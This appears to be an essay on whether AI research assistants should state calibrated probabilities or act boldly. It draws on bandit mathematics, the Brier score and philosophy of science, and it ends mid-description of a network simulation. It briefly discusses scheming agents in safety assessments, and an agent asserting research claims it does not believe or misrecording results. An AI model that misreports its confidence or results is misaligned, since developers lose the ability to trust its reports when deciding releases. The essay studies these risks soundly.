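# Should AI research assistants be calibrated advisors or overconfident explorers?

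## The question and the terms it needs

AI research assistants are systems that run on large language models and do parts of a scientist's job. They read the literature, suggest ideas, write and run code for experiments, and report the results. Some now work on AI safety, helping to find out whether other AI systems behave as their developers intend. Research needs people who pursue ideas that will probably fail, and it also needs people who are right about 90% of the time when they say they are 90% sure. The question is whether an AI research assistant should meet one standard of confidence when it generates ideas and another when it evaluates them.

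Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to make a language model less deceptive. The agent lists 100 ways to do this, tests 20 of them, and applies the one that did best. The developer then asks how likely the resulting model is to be safe.

By this point the agent has proposed ideas, chosen what to test, and stated what it believes. Mistakes in these outputs differ greatly in how much harm they do. A poor idea on the list does almost none, and a poor choice of experiment wastes some computing time, but a wrong answer to the developer's last question could put a dangerous model into use. The agent might also state probabilities earlier, such as the odds that idea 37 will work before testing it, or that a measured improvement is real. Even a justified claim that deception fell on a particular test is much weaker than the claim that the model is safe.

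### Calibration, discrimination, overconfidence and boldness

An agent is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the claims it puts at 70% turn out to be true. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that measuring calibration takes only a confidence score and a judgement of correctness for each example, and that most benchmarks already supply both. They consider how to define those two inputs for open-ended answers an unsolved problem. The developer's last question is harder still, because it concerns a single model and people may not learn the true answer until something goes wrong. Calibration describes an agent's record over many claims, so a single estimate of "95% safe" is only as reliable as the agent's record on similar claims, if it has one.

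Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities or scores to the ideas that turn out better. Say that 10 of the 100 proposals would work. An agent that gives every proposal a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing which to test. Another agent gives the ten good proposals a 90% chance and the ninety bad ones 80%. It is badly calibrated, but anyone who tests from the top of its list will find all ten successes first. A good ranking is enough to choose experiments within a fixed budget, but deciding whether the experiments are worth paying for, or whether to release a model, requires calibrated probabilities. Weather forecasters have long treated calibration and discrimination as separate properties. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, following the meteorologist Allan Murphy, lists both among nine attributes of a forecast's quality,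 using the term "reliability" for calibration.

An overconfident agent states a higher probability of being right, or a narrower range of error, than its record supports. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured this on 100 programming tasks with three models that were at the frontier in early 2026. After one agent wrote a patch, a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance that the patch was correct. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73% and the success rate was 35%. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

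The same experiment shows that calibration can improve while discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures, does not. Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate. GPT-5.2-Codex then lowered its estimates by 11 or 12 points on good and bad patches alike, which improved its calibration but not its discrimination. Discrimination is usually measured as the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it went from 0.58 to 0.55. Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its estimates by 16 points on the failing patches and 8 on the passing ones, and its discrimination rose from 0.55 to 0.64, though with so few tasks that difference could be luck.

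Boldness is a readiness to propose and test ideas that will probably fail. It describes an agent's choices and need not affect the probabilities the agent states. An agent can give an idea a 5% chance of working and still test it, because one success would outweigh many failures. An agent can also be both timid and overconfident, if it tries only small variations on known methods and gives each a 95% chance of working when 70% of them do. The choice a bold agent faces is usually described as one between exploration (trying uncertain options to learn about them) and exploitation (using the option that now looks best).

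### The Brier score

A badly designed score can reward an agent for stating a number that it has no reason to believe. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, had this worry about weather forecasters, who could "hedge" or play the scoring system instead of stating what they expected. Brier's remedy was to score the squared distance between forecast and outcome. Let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who reports the probability q then scores (q − x)², so zero is perfect and lower is better. If the true chance is p, the expected score is

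p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The left side multiplies out to q² − 2pq + p, and adding and subtracting p² gives the right side. Take an idea with a 30% chance of working. An agent that reports 0.6 can expect 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30. An agent that reports 0.3 can expect 0.21, and no other report does as well. (Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so the original figures are twice as large: when it rains on 3 occasions out of 10, a constant forecast of 0.3 scores 0.42 and a constant 0.2 scores 0.44.)

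A score with this feature is called a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines it as a rule that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the outcome's true distribution. The rule is strictly proper if no other report scores equally well in expectation, as is the case for the Brier score.

The formula's first term is symmetrical, so the score penalizes reporting 0 for the 30% idea exactly as much as reporting 0.6. In safety work, those errors are rarely equally bad. The meteorologists' working group describes a similar case with fog at airports, where a missed event is so expensive that deliberate overforecasting may be justified, although squared-error scores punish it harshly. Another way to handle fog is to report the honest probability and act even when it is low, for instance by diverting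 flights at 10%.

The second term, p(1 − p), depends on the idea and not on the report. It is 0.21 for the 30% idea and zero for an idea that is certain to fail. An agent rewarded for Brier scores on its own proposals could therefore do very well by proposing only ideas whose outcome it already knew. The rule rewards honesty about ideas that have already been proposed, but gives the agent no reason to propose uncertain ones. It also doesn't reward ranking alone. Of the two agents with 100 proposals, the one that says 10% every time averages 0.09, while the one with the perfect ranking and the absurd numbers averages 0.58.

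### Automated alignment researchers and safety assessments

An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes, runs and reports experiments to make AI systems safer. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 each had a workspace, a shared forum and a server that scored their ideas, and they decided for themselves what to try next. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is closer to the case of the 100 proposals. It set teams of five agents to work on ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time. One was deception, defined as a model stating under pressure something it knows to be false. Each agent read a survey of the literature and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, ranked a few candidate methods, and wrote up its favourite before testing it.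 It then trained a small model for about half an hour, and a separate evaluator scored the result.

Chen and colleagues also used a held-out test, which the researcher neither sees nor optimises, to check whether the gains were real. A search of this kind needs such a test because of the optimizer's curse, in which the option with the best noisy estimate tends to be worse than estimated. They warn that their own best score is too high for this reason, since it is the highest of roughly 150.

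*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes empirical research, conceptual research (working out what to aim for and how to measure it) and direct work on making a particular system more aligned. In both experiments, human researchers did the conceptual part beforehand by choosing the measure of success. Anthropic suggests that generating many ideas with little effort may make up for a lack of "research taste", the ability to sense which ideas will work. The bottleneck would then move from generating ideas to evaluating them.

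The final evaluation is the overall safety assessment, a term from *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute. It is an estimate, from all the evidence, of the probability that the next generation of an AI agent is not scheming, where a scheming agent covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. The estimate can also cover other kinds of dangerous misalignment. Bowkis and colleagues want the assessment to be calibrated and to show low risk. Whoever makes the estimate must calibrate it, and the model itself must be low-risk, so understating the risk meets neither requirement. In the programme they sketch, people put the early assessments together and agents gradually take over. If an assessment is good enough, the next agent is released and helps to assess its own successor. An overconfident estimate could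 therefore affect every later round, and Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to be hard to spot, partly because many pieces of evidence rest on the same assumptions.

### Four positions

Some people want a single standard of calibration for everything the agent does. Such an agent would judge its ideas as strictly as its results, even while still generating them, and would drop those it expected to fail. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua argues that calibration matters because the first AI systems able to transform the world might misjudge the safety of their plans and build something disastrous without any hidden motive. Hua also worries that skill at forecasting may not carry over to calibration about one's own work. The essay *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* compares future AI advisers to a navigation system on a river with a waterfall ahead, which is useful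 only if its warnings are well calibrated and honest. One commenter replies to Hua that any system capable enough to be dangerous would soon notice and correct its overconfidence. Another observes that the most successful people are mostly not the best calibrated, and suspects that curing an agent's overconfidence might weaken some of its other abilities. The case for a single standard would be stronger if training a model to oversell its proposals also made it oversell its results, and stronger still if an agent that screened its own ideas this way discarded few good ones.

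Others would tolerate or even encourage overconfidence in idea generation, because someone who believes in an idea keeps working on it after the first experiments fail. Gooen (2021), in *Disagreeables and Assessors*, describes a type of intellectual who is excellent at innovation but produces many false positives and is often overconfident. This is a rough guess about people, with no data behind it. A commenter on *Rational Overconfidence*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, argues more mildly that being calibrated about whether one's own ambitious project will succeed is very hard, and that striving for it may help less than getting on with the work. An experiment would support this position if overconfident agents found more good ideas than honest agents with the same budget and the same willingness to try long shots. Unless both groups are equally willing to try long shots, the experiment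 cannot separate the effect of overconfidence from that of boldness. Stories about successful inventors do not provide this evidence, since they leave out the equally confident people who failed.

One can also ask for calibrated probabilities everywhere and allow boldness only in what the agent tries. The agent could give an idea a 5% chance of working and still run the experiment. The mathematician Terence Tao takes roughly this view of mathematics in an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Overconfident AI* (2026). He welcomes tentative proposals as long as whoever makes them flags the uncertainty, and he says current AI tools do not rate their own confidence accurately. Supporting this position requires evidence that a rule for choosing experiments can achieve as much with honest probabilities as an agent achieves with inflated ones. It also requires models that work properly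 on an idea after giving it a 5% chance. If models test ideas less thoroughly after giving them low probabilities, the case for overconfidence becomes stronger.

The remaining proposal is to use separate agents, a proposer that generates ideas and an evaluator that judges them. Whether the proposer is overconfident or merely bold then matters less, because the evaluator supplies the confidence estimate. The case for separation would be stronger if evaluators were better calibrated about ideas they did not produce, and if a single model carried its confidence over when it switched roles. But in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, reviewing agents overestimated patches they had not written. GPT-5.2-Codex favoured patches from its own model by 23 points and Gemini favoured GPT's by 19, but every pairing of author and reviewer was overconfident. Before any code existed, the three models predicted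 the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. An evaluator from a different company may therefore repeat the proposer's mistakes, and a developer would have to measure how far their errors overlap before relying on the separation.

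## The mathematics of exploration: bold choices from calibrated beliefs

To make bold choices with honest probabilities, an agent needs a rule for choosing experiments that accounts for what a success would be worth later. Statisticians have studied such rules since the 1930s, mostly through the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler plays a slot machine with several arms. Each arm pays out at random around its own average, which the gambler can learn only by pulling that arm. Every pull is therefore a choice between exploration, which means trying an arm to learn more about it, and exploitation, which means pulling the arm that looks best so far.

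### The bandit problem and the greedy agent

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) sets out the basic version. There are K arms and T rounds. In each round the agent picks one arm and sees a reward between 0 and 1 from that arm alone. Each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution that the agent does not know. Regret measures how much the agent loses by not knowing the best arm from the start:

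R(T) = μ\*T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)],

where μ\* is the best arm's average reward and μ(aₜ) is the average of the arm picked in round t. An agent that settles on the wrong arm loses the same amount in every round, so its regret grows in proportion to T. A good agent's regret grows more slowly, and its average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

In alignment research, an arm could be a method for making a model less deceptive, and a pull could be one experiment. The original application of bandit problems was medicine, where a doctor chooses a treatment for each patient in turn and wants to find the best one while harming as few patients as possible. Philosophers of science such as Kevin Zollman have since used them to model communities of scientists.

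The simplest agent, called greedy, always picks the arm with the highest estimated average. In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) simulated a greedy agent with three arms that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Knowing nothing about the arms, the agent starts by expecting 50% from each. If it tries the 70% arm first and succeeds twice, its estimate for that arm rises while the other two stay at 50%. It then keeps pulling the same arm, and the estimate settles at 70%. Over 10,000 simulated runs of 1,000 rounds, the greedy agent's average loss per round never fell to zero. An agent stuck on the 70% arm is well calibrated about that arm, since it expects 70% and gets 70%. Better calibration there would not help, because the agent's mistake is never trying the others.

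### Upper confidence bounds

The upper confidence bound rule adds a bonus to each arm's average. The agent pulls every arm once and from then on picks the arm with the highest index:

index = average reward so far + √(2 log T / n),

where n is the number of times it has pulled that arm. The bonus comes from a confidence interval. For a fixed number of pulls, the true average lies further than the bonus from the observed average with a probability of at most 2/T⁴. The index is therefore a deliberate overestimate, as *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes it, and it gets closer to the truth as data come in.

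An agent has 1,000 rounds in which to choose between two methods. The established one has averaged 0.6 over 400 trials, and a newer one has averaged 0.4 over 25. Adding their bonuses of 0.19 and 0.74 gives indices of 0.79 and 1.14, so the agent tries the newer method. If that method goes on averaging 0.4, its index drops below 0.79 after 93 trials in all, and the agent returns to the established one. Throughout, the agent's estimate for the newer method is 0.4, and it should report that number if asked. The index of 1.14 would make no sense as a forecast because no method can average more than 1.

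Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, call the general principle optimism in the face of uncertainty. The agent considers every state of the world consistent with its data and acts as if the most favourable one were true. If the option it chooses is as good as hoped, the agent gains, and if not, it gets data that shrink the bonus.

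To see why this works, suppose every arm's true average lies within its bonus of the observed average, as is almost certain. The best arm's index is then at least μ\*. If the agent picks another arm a, that arm's index must be at least as high, but it can be at most μ(a) plus twice the bonus. So μ\* − μ(a) is at most twice the bonus, which shrinks each time a is pulled. An arm that is worse than the best by Δ can therefore get at most about 8 log T / Δ² pulls, or about 2,300 for a difference of 0.2 and 100,000 rounds. Total regret grows no faster than √(KT log T), and *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* also proves that no algorithm can guarantee better than the order of √(KT), so inflating the estimates themselves could improve this guarantee very little.

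The guarantee depends on having many trials for each option. An agent with 100 proposals and a budget of 20 experiments cannot try every proposal even once, which the rule requires. It has to judge which proposals are promising before testing any of them.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling starts from such opinions. William Thompson proposed it in 1933 for clinical trials, and researchers largely ignored it for most of the following 80 years. The agent holds a probability distribution over each arm's success rate, called the prior before any trials and the posterior once the agent has updated it on results. In each round the agent draws one success rate at random from each arm's posterior, picks the arm with the highest draw, and updates that arm's distribution on the result.

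When every trial either succeeds or fails, an agent can track its beliefs about each arm with two numbers, α and β. Both start at 1 if all success rates seem equally likely. Each success adds 1 to α, each failure adds 1 to β, and the expected success rate is α/(α + β). A greedy agent picks the arm with the highest expected rate. Thompson sampling differs only in that it compares success rates drawn at random from the same beliefs.

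Russo and colleagues give an example with three actions. The agent has tried actions 1 and 2 a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and action 3 only five times, with two successes. It estimates a success rate of about 0.4 for both action 2 and action 3, but it is almost sure about action 2 and very unsure about action 3. A greedy agent would choose action 1 more or less forever. An agent that sometimes explores at random would try actions 2 and 3 equally often when exploring, although action 2 has almost no chance of being the best. Thompson sampling picks actions 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18.

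Those figures are also the agent's probabilities that each action is the best one. Because the agent tries each action with exactly that probability, errors in its beliefs lead directly to wasted trials. Russo and colleagues tested this with three actions whose true success rates averaged about 2%, 1% and 0.5%. One version of the agent began with accurate priors, and another treated every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, so it initially expected half of its trials to succeed. Over 10,000 simulations, the agent with inflated expectations learned more slowly and had higher regret. Its estimates still moved towards the truth because it kept updating them, and an overconfident agent that discounted its failures would do worse.

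### One trial of a new method

A smaller example shows the difference between overconfidence and planning. An agent has ten trials and can use either of two methods in each. The known method scores 0.5 per trial. The new method has a 30% chance of scoring 1 every time and otherwise always scores 0, so trying it once shows which is true.

If it stays with the known method, it collects 5. If it tests the new method first, it has a 30% chance of collecting 10. It has a 70% chance of getting nothing from the first trial, in which case it goes back to the known method for the other nine and collects 4.5. The expected total from testing the new method first is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4.5 = 6.15.

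A calibrated agent that looks only one trial ahead never tests the new method, because it compares the new method's 0.3 with the known method's 0.5. Its estimate won't change later, since trials of the known method teach it nothing about the new one. An overconfident agent that puts the new method's chance at 60% runs the test, because 0.6 is higher than 0.5. A calibrated agent that plans over all ten trials also runs the test, while still putting the new method's chance at 30%.

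With N trials left and a chance p that the new method works, testing it first yields an expected pN + (1 − p) × 0.5(N − 1), against 0.5N for the known method. Testing is better when p is greater than 1/(N + 1). If p is 30%, testing is better with three or more trials left (1.60 against 1.50 at three) but slightly worse with two (0.95 against 1). With ten trials left, any idea with more than about a 9% chance of working is worth testing, and with 99 left the threshold falls to 1%.

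Overconfidence can make up for a failure to plan, but only by luck, because the right amount to overestimate a method's chance of working depends on the true chance and the number of trials left. The table adds a new method with a 2% chance of working, a chance the overconfident agent also puts at 60%.

| Agent with ten trials | Expected total, 30% idea | Expected total, 2% idea |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, looks one trial ahead | 5.00 | 5.00 |
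| Overconfident, looks one trial ahead | 6.15 | 4.61 |
| Calibrated, plans over all ten trials | 6.15 | 5.00 |
| Calibrated, uses Thompson sampling | 5.82 | 4.92 |

Thompson sampling does fairly well on both ideas without any planning. It has a 30% chance of testing the 30% idea in each round until it has done so once, so the chance that it never tests the idea in ten rounds is under 3%. It loses some value because it often delays the test and sometimes runs it in the last round, when the result is no longer useful.

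The overconfident agent loses only 0.5 by wasting a trial on a single 2% idea. If it had an endless supply of such ideas and believed in each of them equally, it would try one after another until something worked, and it could expect to collect about 1.0 instead of 5. Overconfidence increases exploration only if it favours the untested option. An agent that overrates every option by the same amount ranks them as before and explores no more than a calibrated one.

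### Short-sighted agents

The agent that looks one trial ahead is a simple case of a general result. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies a long line of agents who face the same two arms. Each agent sees all the earlier results, picks the arm that seems best for itself, and leaves. The paper's motivating example is customers reading product reviews, but the model also fits a series of AI agents that share a record of experiments, each rewarded only for its own result.

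These agents can fail permanently if the better arm does badly in the first few trials and the worse arm never does badly enough to make anyone reconsider. Nobody pulls the better arm again, so its poor average never gets corrected. Before this paper, the standard example had the better arm fail in every one of its initial trials, which becomes extremely unlikely as their number grows. Banihashem and colleagues proved that the chance of permanent failure falls much more slowly. When the two arms are close in quality, the minimum chance falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of initial trials, so quadrupling that number only halves it.

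This can happen even when the agents' beliefs are correct. Suppose the agents update perfectly on a prior that matches how the arms' averages arise, and that they initially expect 0.1 more from arm 1 than from arm 2. Then there is at least a 10% chance that nobody ever tries arm 2, including in some cases where arm 2 is better. Calibrated agents cannot expect their estimates to drift up or down, so arm 1's expected advantage, averaged over all possible histories, stays at 0.1. An agent tries arm 2 only when that expected advantage is zero or negative. The average can therefore be 0.1 only if there are histories in which nobody tries arm 2, and since the advantage can never exceed 1, those histories must have a combined probability of at least 10%. In the worked example, the expected difference is 0.2 and the chance of never testing is 100%, because the known method's results contain no surprises.

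Banihashem and colleagues then gave the agents an optimism bonus of √(η/n) for an arm with n trials, where η (eta) sets the strength. A fixed η makes permanent failure less likely, and the chance can fall exponentially as η rises, but the remaining chance still makes expected regret grow in proportion to the number of agents. To prevent this, η has to grow with the logarithm of the number of agents, which turns the agents' behaviour into the upper confidence bound rule. In simulations with success rates of 55% and 45%, and of 51% and 49%, failures were common over 1,000 rounds. Stronger optimism made them rarer, but they still occurred in runs of 10,000 rounds.

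Only some of the agents need to be optimists. If each agent has some fixed chance of being strongly optimistic, the optimists try the better arm often enough for the others to see its value in the shared record. Regret then grows at close to the best possible rate, although the constant gets worse as optimists become rarer. Pessimism did not help at any strength. These findings suggest that a team of research agents may need only a few bold members if everyone can see all the results.

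These theorems concern only what the agents choose. An agent runs the same sequence of trials whether it believes its inflated index or merely acts on it, and Banihashem and colleagues note that optimism in their model can also be read as a taste for risk. The theorems therefore support bold choices, but give no reason to prefer that those choices come from overconfident beliefs. They also assume that every outcome is recorded accurately, and optimists who recorded what they hoped to see would mislead the agents who rely on them.

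A little planning may not be enough to prevent lasting failures. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) let each agent make several decisions in a row and plan perfectly over them. Lasting failures still occurred with positive probability for every prior in their two-armed model, provided that trials had a small cost. This held even when each agent cared only about the best of its own tries. Their proven lower bound on the chance of failure shrinks quickly as agents get more decisions, but how fast the true chance shrinks is not yet known. An agent with two trials expects 0.95 from testing the 30% idea first and 1 from using the known method, so it declines the test. A thousand such agents in a row would all decline and collect 1,000 in total, while a single agent planning over the same 2,000 trials could expect about 1,300. An AI agent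 that plans only to the end of its own session could have the same problem, however well calibrated it is.

Greedy agents do well in some problems, however. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) found the exact condition under which they succeed when the agent knows something about how the arms' rewards are related. When the condition holds, the problem is so easy that almost any algorithm succeeds. Earlier work found that greedy agents also do well in various settings with very many nearly optimal arms. If most of an agent's proposals were close to the best available, it would have little need to explore deliberately.

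### Keeping the best of many ideas

Adding up rewards from every round suits advertising and medicine better than it suits research. A developer who tests 20 methods and applies one cares mainly about that one. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* also covers this version of the problem, in which the agent picks one arm at the end and only the quality of that choice counts. The upper confidence bound rule still does well, but other methods can do better. With enough rounds, alternating between the arms and then picking the one that performed best can make the expected final error shrink almost exponentially, because the agent no longer has a reason to avoid bad arms along the way.

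Keeping only the best result also changes which ideas are worth testing. Suppose a safe idea is certain to be worth 5, while a long shot has a 10% chance of being worth 30 and is otherwise worth nothing. One long shot has an expected value of 3, so an agent that judges ideas one at a time would reject them all. But the best of 20 independent long shots is worth 30 unless they all fail, which has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The expected value of the best is therefore 30 × 0.88, or about 26. Twenty safe ideas would still be worth only 5, because the developer uses just one. Even with two long shots, the expected value of the best is 5.7, which is more than the safe idea is worth.

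If the true chance is only 0.5% but the agent still says 10%, the probability that at least one of the 20 ideas works is 9.5%. The expected best result is then 2.9, and the agent would have given up a certain 5 for it. The 20 long shots break even with the safe idea when each has about a 0.9% chance, so the developer needs to know whether their chances are above or below that. A good ranking isn't enough to show this, because the best 20 of 100 proposals might all have a chance of 0.5%.

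A mixed portfolio makes the error less harmful. With one safe idea and 19 long shots, the expected value of the best result is about 26.6 if each long shot has a 10% chance of success, and about 7.3 if each has a 0.5% chance. The long shots are therefore worth adding in either case if tests are free. But if each test cost 0.2, the 19 long shots at 0.5% would cost 3.8 and add only 2.3 to the expected value.

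The calculation also assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently. If all 20 were variations on one idea, and all succeeded or failed together, the expected best would fall back to 3. A bold agent therefore has to propose varied ideas, and inflated confidence in a favourite makes that harder. Finally, the developer must be able to recognise the idea that worked. If the tests are noisy, the optimizer's curse applies, and the top-scoring idea may not be the best one.

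### When failed trials are cheap

Both worked examples treat a failed trial as a small loss with no lasting effect. The basic bandit model builds in this assumption by keeping rewards between 0 and 1, so no single pull can cause a large loss. The arms also stay the same whatever the agent does, so it can always return to an earlier choice.

Russo and colleagues compare two kinds of advertisement. A website can show a different banner to each visitor, and a bad one loses a few clicks. A highway banner might stay up for months in front of every driver, so the advertiser gets little data and loses a lot from a mistake. Training a small model for half an hour to test an alignment method, as the agents in the experiment by Chen and colleagues did, is like showing a banner to one website visitor. Deploying a model to millions of people is closer to putting up a highway banner, and if the model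 is dangerous, the developer may be unable to undo the damage.

The first worked example can come out differently if failures are irreversible. If a failed trial of the new method also does damage worth C, testing first yields 6.15 − 0.7C, so it is worthwhile only when C is below about 1.6. If a failure ends everything, so that the agent cannot go back to the known method, testing first yields 0.3 × 10 = 3, compared with 5 from the known method. With N trials left, the comparison is pN against 0.5N, so the new method needs a better than 50% chance of working, however large N is. When failures were reversible, a longer future lowered the required chance, because the agent had more time to use what it learned.

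A developer who used the upper confidence bound rule to decide which model to release would tend to favour the least tested one, since it has the largest bonus. For cases that call for caution, Russo and colleagues suggest allowing only actions whose expected reward is above some minimum. This safeguard works only if the expectations are accurate, because an agent that overstates the expected reward of its favourite option will get it past the minimum. The minimum also applies only to the average reward, so a model that is usually excellent and occasionally catastrophic could still pass.

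The developer could use the lower confidence bound, which is the average minus the bonus, to decide what to release. It favours options that have done well over many trials. It would be a poor rule for the search itself, since the pessimistic agents studied by Banihashem and colleagues were as prone to permanent failure as greedy agents. But both bounds come from the same average and number of trials, so a developer can choose experiments with the upper bound and releases with the lower one, as long as the agent has not inflated the average.

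## Arguments and simulations about stubborn scientists

A bandit algorithm can give an option a low estimate and keep testing it, because it estimates and chooses in separate steps. Scientists may find this harder, since a single theory can take up years of a career. Philosophers of science have asked whether it is reasonable to work on a theory without believing it. Some have argued that science needs people who cling to their theories, and others have simulated communities of scientists to find out when stubbornness helps.

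### Working on a theory without believing it

In 1980, the medical consensus was that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. Around that time, Barry Marshall and Robert Warren began the work on a bacterial theory of many ulcers that eventually won them a Nobel Prize. *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* (Fleisher, 2022) points out that the evidence was against them when they started. The acid theory had produced reasonably successful treatments, and a well-known study suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. The study turned out to be misleading, but a calibrated doctor in 1980 would probably have given the bacterial theory a low probability.

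Fleisher defends the decision to work on it anyway, using a distinction that the philosopher Larry Laudan drew in 1978. Accepting a theory means, roughly, believing it, and requires good evidence. Pursuing a theory means doing research on it, for example by running experiments or answering objections, and can make sense much earlier. Some reasons for pursuit have little to do with whether the theory is true. Most testable theories are false, but testability is still a strong reason to pursue one, because researchers learn something whatever the result. Suppose an idea has a 5% chance of working and takes half an hour to test. Ideas like it take an average of 10 hours of testing per success, while ideas with a 20% chance and a 100-hour test take 500. An agent can therefore have a good reason to test the less likely idea first.

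Fleisher's *Rational Endorsement* describes a stronger commitment using the example of Ellie, an imaginary entomologist who studies a brightly coloured moth. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is toxic. A newer hypothesis is that the moths use the colours to signal to each other. Ellie thinks the warning theory is more likely, but she takes up the signalling theory because so few people are working on it. She plans her research around it, defends it in print and sometimes asserts that it is true. Outside work, she admits that she doesn't believe it.

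Fleisher calls this attitude endorsement. People who endorse a theory treat it as a premise in their research, feel obliged to defend it, and stick with it when contrary evidence turns up. Endorsement also requires that they don't know the theory is false and that they are trying to help the field as a whole. Because the field benefits when somebody develops the best case for a theory, a researcher can reasonably endorse one they think is probably false, even though believing it would be irrational.

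In a standard example from this debate, an atheist scientist can get a grant only by sincerely coming to believe in God. The grant would pay for research that leads to many new truths. Fleisher shares the common intuition that the belief would be irrational however many truths followed, but thinks the scientist could reasonably endorse theism. An overconfident explorer similarly holds a belief that its evidence does not support and makes more discoveries as a result. If Fleisher is right, the explorer could make the same discoveries by committing to a line of research, without the false belief.

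Endorsement would cause trouble in an AI agent that also gives advice, because it includes being willing to assert things one does not believe. Ellie's colleagues know that researchers argue for their own theories, and they can ask her privately what she believes. A developer who reads in an agent's report that a method reduces deception may be unable to tell whether the agent believes this or is only arguing for it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought that scientists should not favour theories at all. According to *Is Scientific Theory Commitment Doxastic or Practical* (2003), he saw their proper role as supplying probabilities for hypotheses, which the rest of society can use to make decisions. An agent could combine the two views by planning its work around an unlikely idea, as Ellie does, and stating the idea's probability in every report.

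### Does persistence need conviction?

Some philosophers think science needs stubborn believers. *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* (Gabriel and O'Connor, 2024) quotes Karl Popper's view that "a limited amount of dogmatism is necessary for progress", because new theories can prove themselves only if someone tenaciously defends the old ones. It also cites Miriam Solomon, who argued that such biases helped the correct theory of continental drift persist and spread. Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt drew a similar lesson from a dispute over small skeletons from the Indonesian island of Flores, because the disagreement led both sides to look for new evidence.

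In *The Mix Matters*, Justin, Šešelja and colleagues object that De Cruz and De Smedt confuse belief with inquiry. A scientist can keep looking for new evidence while suspending judgement about the theory. This answers the philosophical argument, but in practice people who don't believe in an idea may still give up on it too soon.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks the right attitude depends on a person's role. Mavericks bet on a small chance of a large advance, and they need to keep building on their own ideas without anyone's approval. Acting as if overconfident is the most effective way the commenter knows to do this. Advisers need accurate probabilities, so they have less freedom to boost their own motivation, which would probably distort their estimates. As a maverick, the commenter tries to feel more confident while keeping explicit beliefs as accurate as possible,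 but reports only personal experience and doesn't measure how well this works. The commenter also cites a simulation in which scientists who avoided approaches others had already taken did far better than those who followed others. But the simulated mavericks differed from the followers in where they searched, not in how confident they were, and the commenter considers such simulations very weak evidence.

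It is unclear how far the need for conviction carries over to AI agents. A language model has no career to lose, and a developer can tell it to run 20 trials of an idea before giving up, even if it expects the idea to fail. However, language models learn from human writing, and people who call an idea hopeless seldom test it thoroughly, so a model may have picked up the same habit. A developer could check by giving identical agents the same idea, telling some it has a 5% chance of working and others 60%, and comparing how thoroughly they test it. If the low number made agents less thorough, the developer could show the estimates only to the evaluator, not to the agents that run the experiments.

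A commenter on Hua's post observed that the most successful people are mostly not the best calibrated. Another replied that selection effects and people's general weakness at prediction probably explain most of this. For example, suppose 1,000 overconfident people and 1,000 calibrated people each consider starting a risky company. All of the overconfident people and 100 of the calibrated ones go ahead, and each company has a 1% chance of great success. About ten of the eleven great successes will belong to overconfident people, although confidence did not help any company succeed. It did make more people try, which matters for exploration, but calibrated people who thought the prize worth a 1% chance would have tried too.

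The two commenters also disagreed about how hard it is to correct overconfidence. The one who had pointed to selection effects said it takes basically no effort, since an agent can lower whatever confidence it has. A uniform correction would also leave the agent's ranking of ideas unchanged. The other commenter doubted that the correction would be so easy, and expected agents to stay miscalibrated on questions whose true answers take a lot of work to find, such as whether a model is safe to release.

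### How a community settles on the worse method

Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, turned from individuals to groups by simulating a network of scientists who face a two-armed bandit. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain the model with doctors who can prescribe either of two drugs. Everyone knows that drug A works 50% of the time. Drug B is new and works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each doctor starts with a random probability that B is the better drug. Every round then has three steps:

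1. Each doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug that seems better to that doctor.
2. Each doctor sees the results of these treatments and of those by linked colleagues.
3. Each doctor updates the probability that B is better, using Bayes's rule.

The simulation stops when everyone prescribes A or everyone is almost certain that B is better.

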